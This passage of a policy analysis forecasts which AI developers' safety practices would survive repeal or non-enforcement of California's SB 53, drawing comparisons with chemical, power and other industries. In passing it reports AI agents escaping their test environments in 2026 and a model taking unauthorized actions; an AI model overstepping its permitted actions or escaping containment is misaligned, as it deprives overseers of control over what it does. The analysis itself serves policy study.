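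Hospitals kept up much of their Covid-19 reporting while it was voluntary, but they still had a system for submitting it and expected reporting to become mandatory again. After a repeal, California might close its channel for AI incident reports, as CISA did for chemical plants. An incident report also records the developer's own failure, and a prosecutor might be able to use it.

Developers would probably keep publishing frameworks because the documents cost little to produce and people would notice if they were missing. The content is more likely to get worse. Most English restaurants with poor hygiene ratings don't display the sticker on the door, and a developer could similarly publish a model report but leave out a test that went badly.

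Monitoring of AI agents inside the company has a roughly even chance of surviving repeal. SB 53 requires little on this beyond summaries of risk assessments, so repeal would remove only a small part of the pressure to monitor. The incidents of 2026 gave developers their own reasons to watch their agents, but monitoring takes staff time, and outsiders would rarely notice if it lapsed.

### The most contested rows

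A filter that blocks questions about pathogens mainly protects people who will never pay the developer. The same was true of the smog controls that power companies had bought and then ran less. A filter may be even easier to neglect, because a developer can loosen it with a software change, and customers who had complained about refusals would welcome the change.

Developers have more to fear than the power companies did. Researchers can probe a public model and publish what they find, and if an attacker used a chatbot, investigators might well find the record. The White House has also shown that it will pull a model it considers dangerous. These pressures are strongest for gross failures, so developers would probably keep the main filters and relax the treatment of borderline requests. The forecast probability of "kept" is only slightly above even because one or two companies might go further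 to win customers. If a developer gained market share by advertising fewer refusals, that would be good reason to lower the forecast.

SB 53 doesn't require outside review, yet developers have been inviting more of it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. Paying for a thorough review may also make a developer look as if it has less to hide, as a voluntary audit did for small British companies.

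But many of those companies gave up the audit anyway. A developer can also keep the word "review" while narrowing what the reviewer sees, choosing a friendlier firm or refusing publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states an "aim" to submit its Risk Reports to independent parties, which is a fairly soft commitment. If regulation no longer looked likely, developers would have less reason to put up with critical reviewers. Most would probably still employ an auditor, and the best might still give the auditor real access, so outside review seems more likely to be "thinned" than "dropped".

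Promises to delay development look more likely to survive than they did a few months ago. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Earlier in the year, it had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

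Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now means giving up roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind, but a single day's trading so soon after a listing is weak evidence.

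*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives less reason for hope. In its calibrated race model, three competing developers get through the "takeoff" period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The White House accord doesn't slow them in the model because each company can still choose how much effort to put into capability research, and a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone. These figures depend on assumptions about how the companies compete, so it is easier to believe that a common rule would slow development than that takeoff would last 69 months.

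Anthropic was also leading the race when it called for a slowdown, as Karpf points out. A company that is behind would find it harder to give up six weeks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants had far less at stake than a company does, but the result fits the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival.

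Short delays that a company chooses for itself will therefore probably continue. An advance promise to stop at a stated threshold for as long as necessary is much less likely to survive in a form that could seriously burden the company. Repeal might even encourage bolder promises, since California could no longer fine a developer for breaking them, but those promises would be less reliable.

### Three ways the laws could lose their force

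Under the first scenario, repeal without replacement, the forecasts in the table apply. American authorities would lose the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments, and employees would lose SB 53's specific whistleblower protections. The EU's duties and older state laws would remain, unless a broad federal override also removed some of those state laws, which would make misuse safeguards less secure.

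In the second scenario, Congress overrides the state laws and replaces them with a weaker duty. The bills proposed so far would add audits or a federal power to block unsafe models, but negotiators could drop those provisions and leave only a duty to publish a framework and report serious incidents.

Incident reporting would then probably continue, because an agency would receive the reports and developers would face a penalty for withholding them. Published frameworks would also survive, although many would shrink towards the federal minimum. Outside review would depend on whether the audits stayed in the bill. If Congress considered audits but left them out, a developer could reasonably tell critics that legislators hadn't thought them necessary.

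The wording on liability might matter more than any of these duties. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says he wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, and doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. If it did, the courts could no longer act as an outside enforcer. Companies would then probably weaken their misuse safeguards, since fear of lawsuits is one of the main reasons to keep them.

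In the third scenario, the laws remain in effect but nobody enforces them. Visible practices would be most likely to survive, because anyone can notice a missing framework and a developer wouldn't want to give the next Attorney General an easy case. Employees who suffered retaliation could still sue, because that right doesn't depend on the Attorney General. Companies would probably keep reporting incidents, but they would be tempted to decide that borderline events didn't meet the definition.

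The safety work described in a framework would be more at risk than the document itself. A developer might describe a thorough testing programme but run a shorter one, and no one outside the company would know without an investigation. This could happen in California without any decision to stop enforcement, if the state never acquires the expertise to check what companies tell it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

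Incident reporting differs most between repeal and non-enforcement, followed by outside review and published documents. Weight security hardly differs, since developers have their own reasons to protect the weights. Capability tests and internal monitoring might fare about equally badly in both cases, but after a repeal the public would at least know that nobody was checking.

### Where the comparison with other industries is weak

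The earlier cases mostly involved hundreds or thousands of firms, so an average across them was informative. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the risk may depend on the least careful one. If four developers kept their biological safeguards and a fifth dropped them, the table would show the practice as kept, but anyone seeking help with a biological weapon could use the fifth developer's model.

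A small number of firms can also watch one another, and might coordinate more easily than thousands of chemical plants could. Competition between them makes this harder. One expert in the survey of 272 had seen competition lead to unsafe behaviour in the car and chemical industries, and suspected that the pressure on AI developers would be stronger because the winner might take everything. A developer that expects the leader to pull permanently ahead has much more reason to cut a test short than a valve plant that loses a few orders to a cheaper rival and can win them back next year.

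Safety work also has to grow with the models, whereas a machine guard that worked in 2003 will still protect a hand today. Suppose a developer's tests cover 18 of the 20 dangerous tasks that its current model might manage. Two years later, its new model might manage 40. If the developer still runs the same tests, the practice would count as fully kept in a survey, although coverage has fallen from 90% to 45%. If "kept" meant keeping up with capability, the chances in the table would have to be lower, especially for capability tests and internal monitoring. Equipment already paid for helps less here than it did in factories, because a new model may need new safeguards.

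A safety practice has a better chance of lasting if firms chose it than if a regulator imposed it on unwilling firms. Washington's employers mostly took up ergonomics because of a rule or the prospect of one, whereas several AI developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, and some of their staff joined to work on safety. Still, these companies made their early promises when their models were much weaker and the promised safeguards placed little burden on them.

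The last difference is in how firms learn from their mistakes. Roofing companies and grocers soon find out about their lapses. AI developers got similar feedback about containment when agents escaped their test environments in 2026, and they responded within weeks. But they get almost no feedback about catastrophic misuse. A developer that relaxed its biological safeguards might see several years of higher sales and no attack, whether or not the change had been dangerous, and its safety staff would have little evidence to support their case against relaxing them further.
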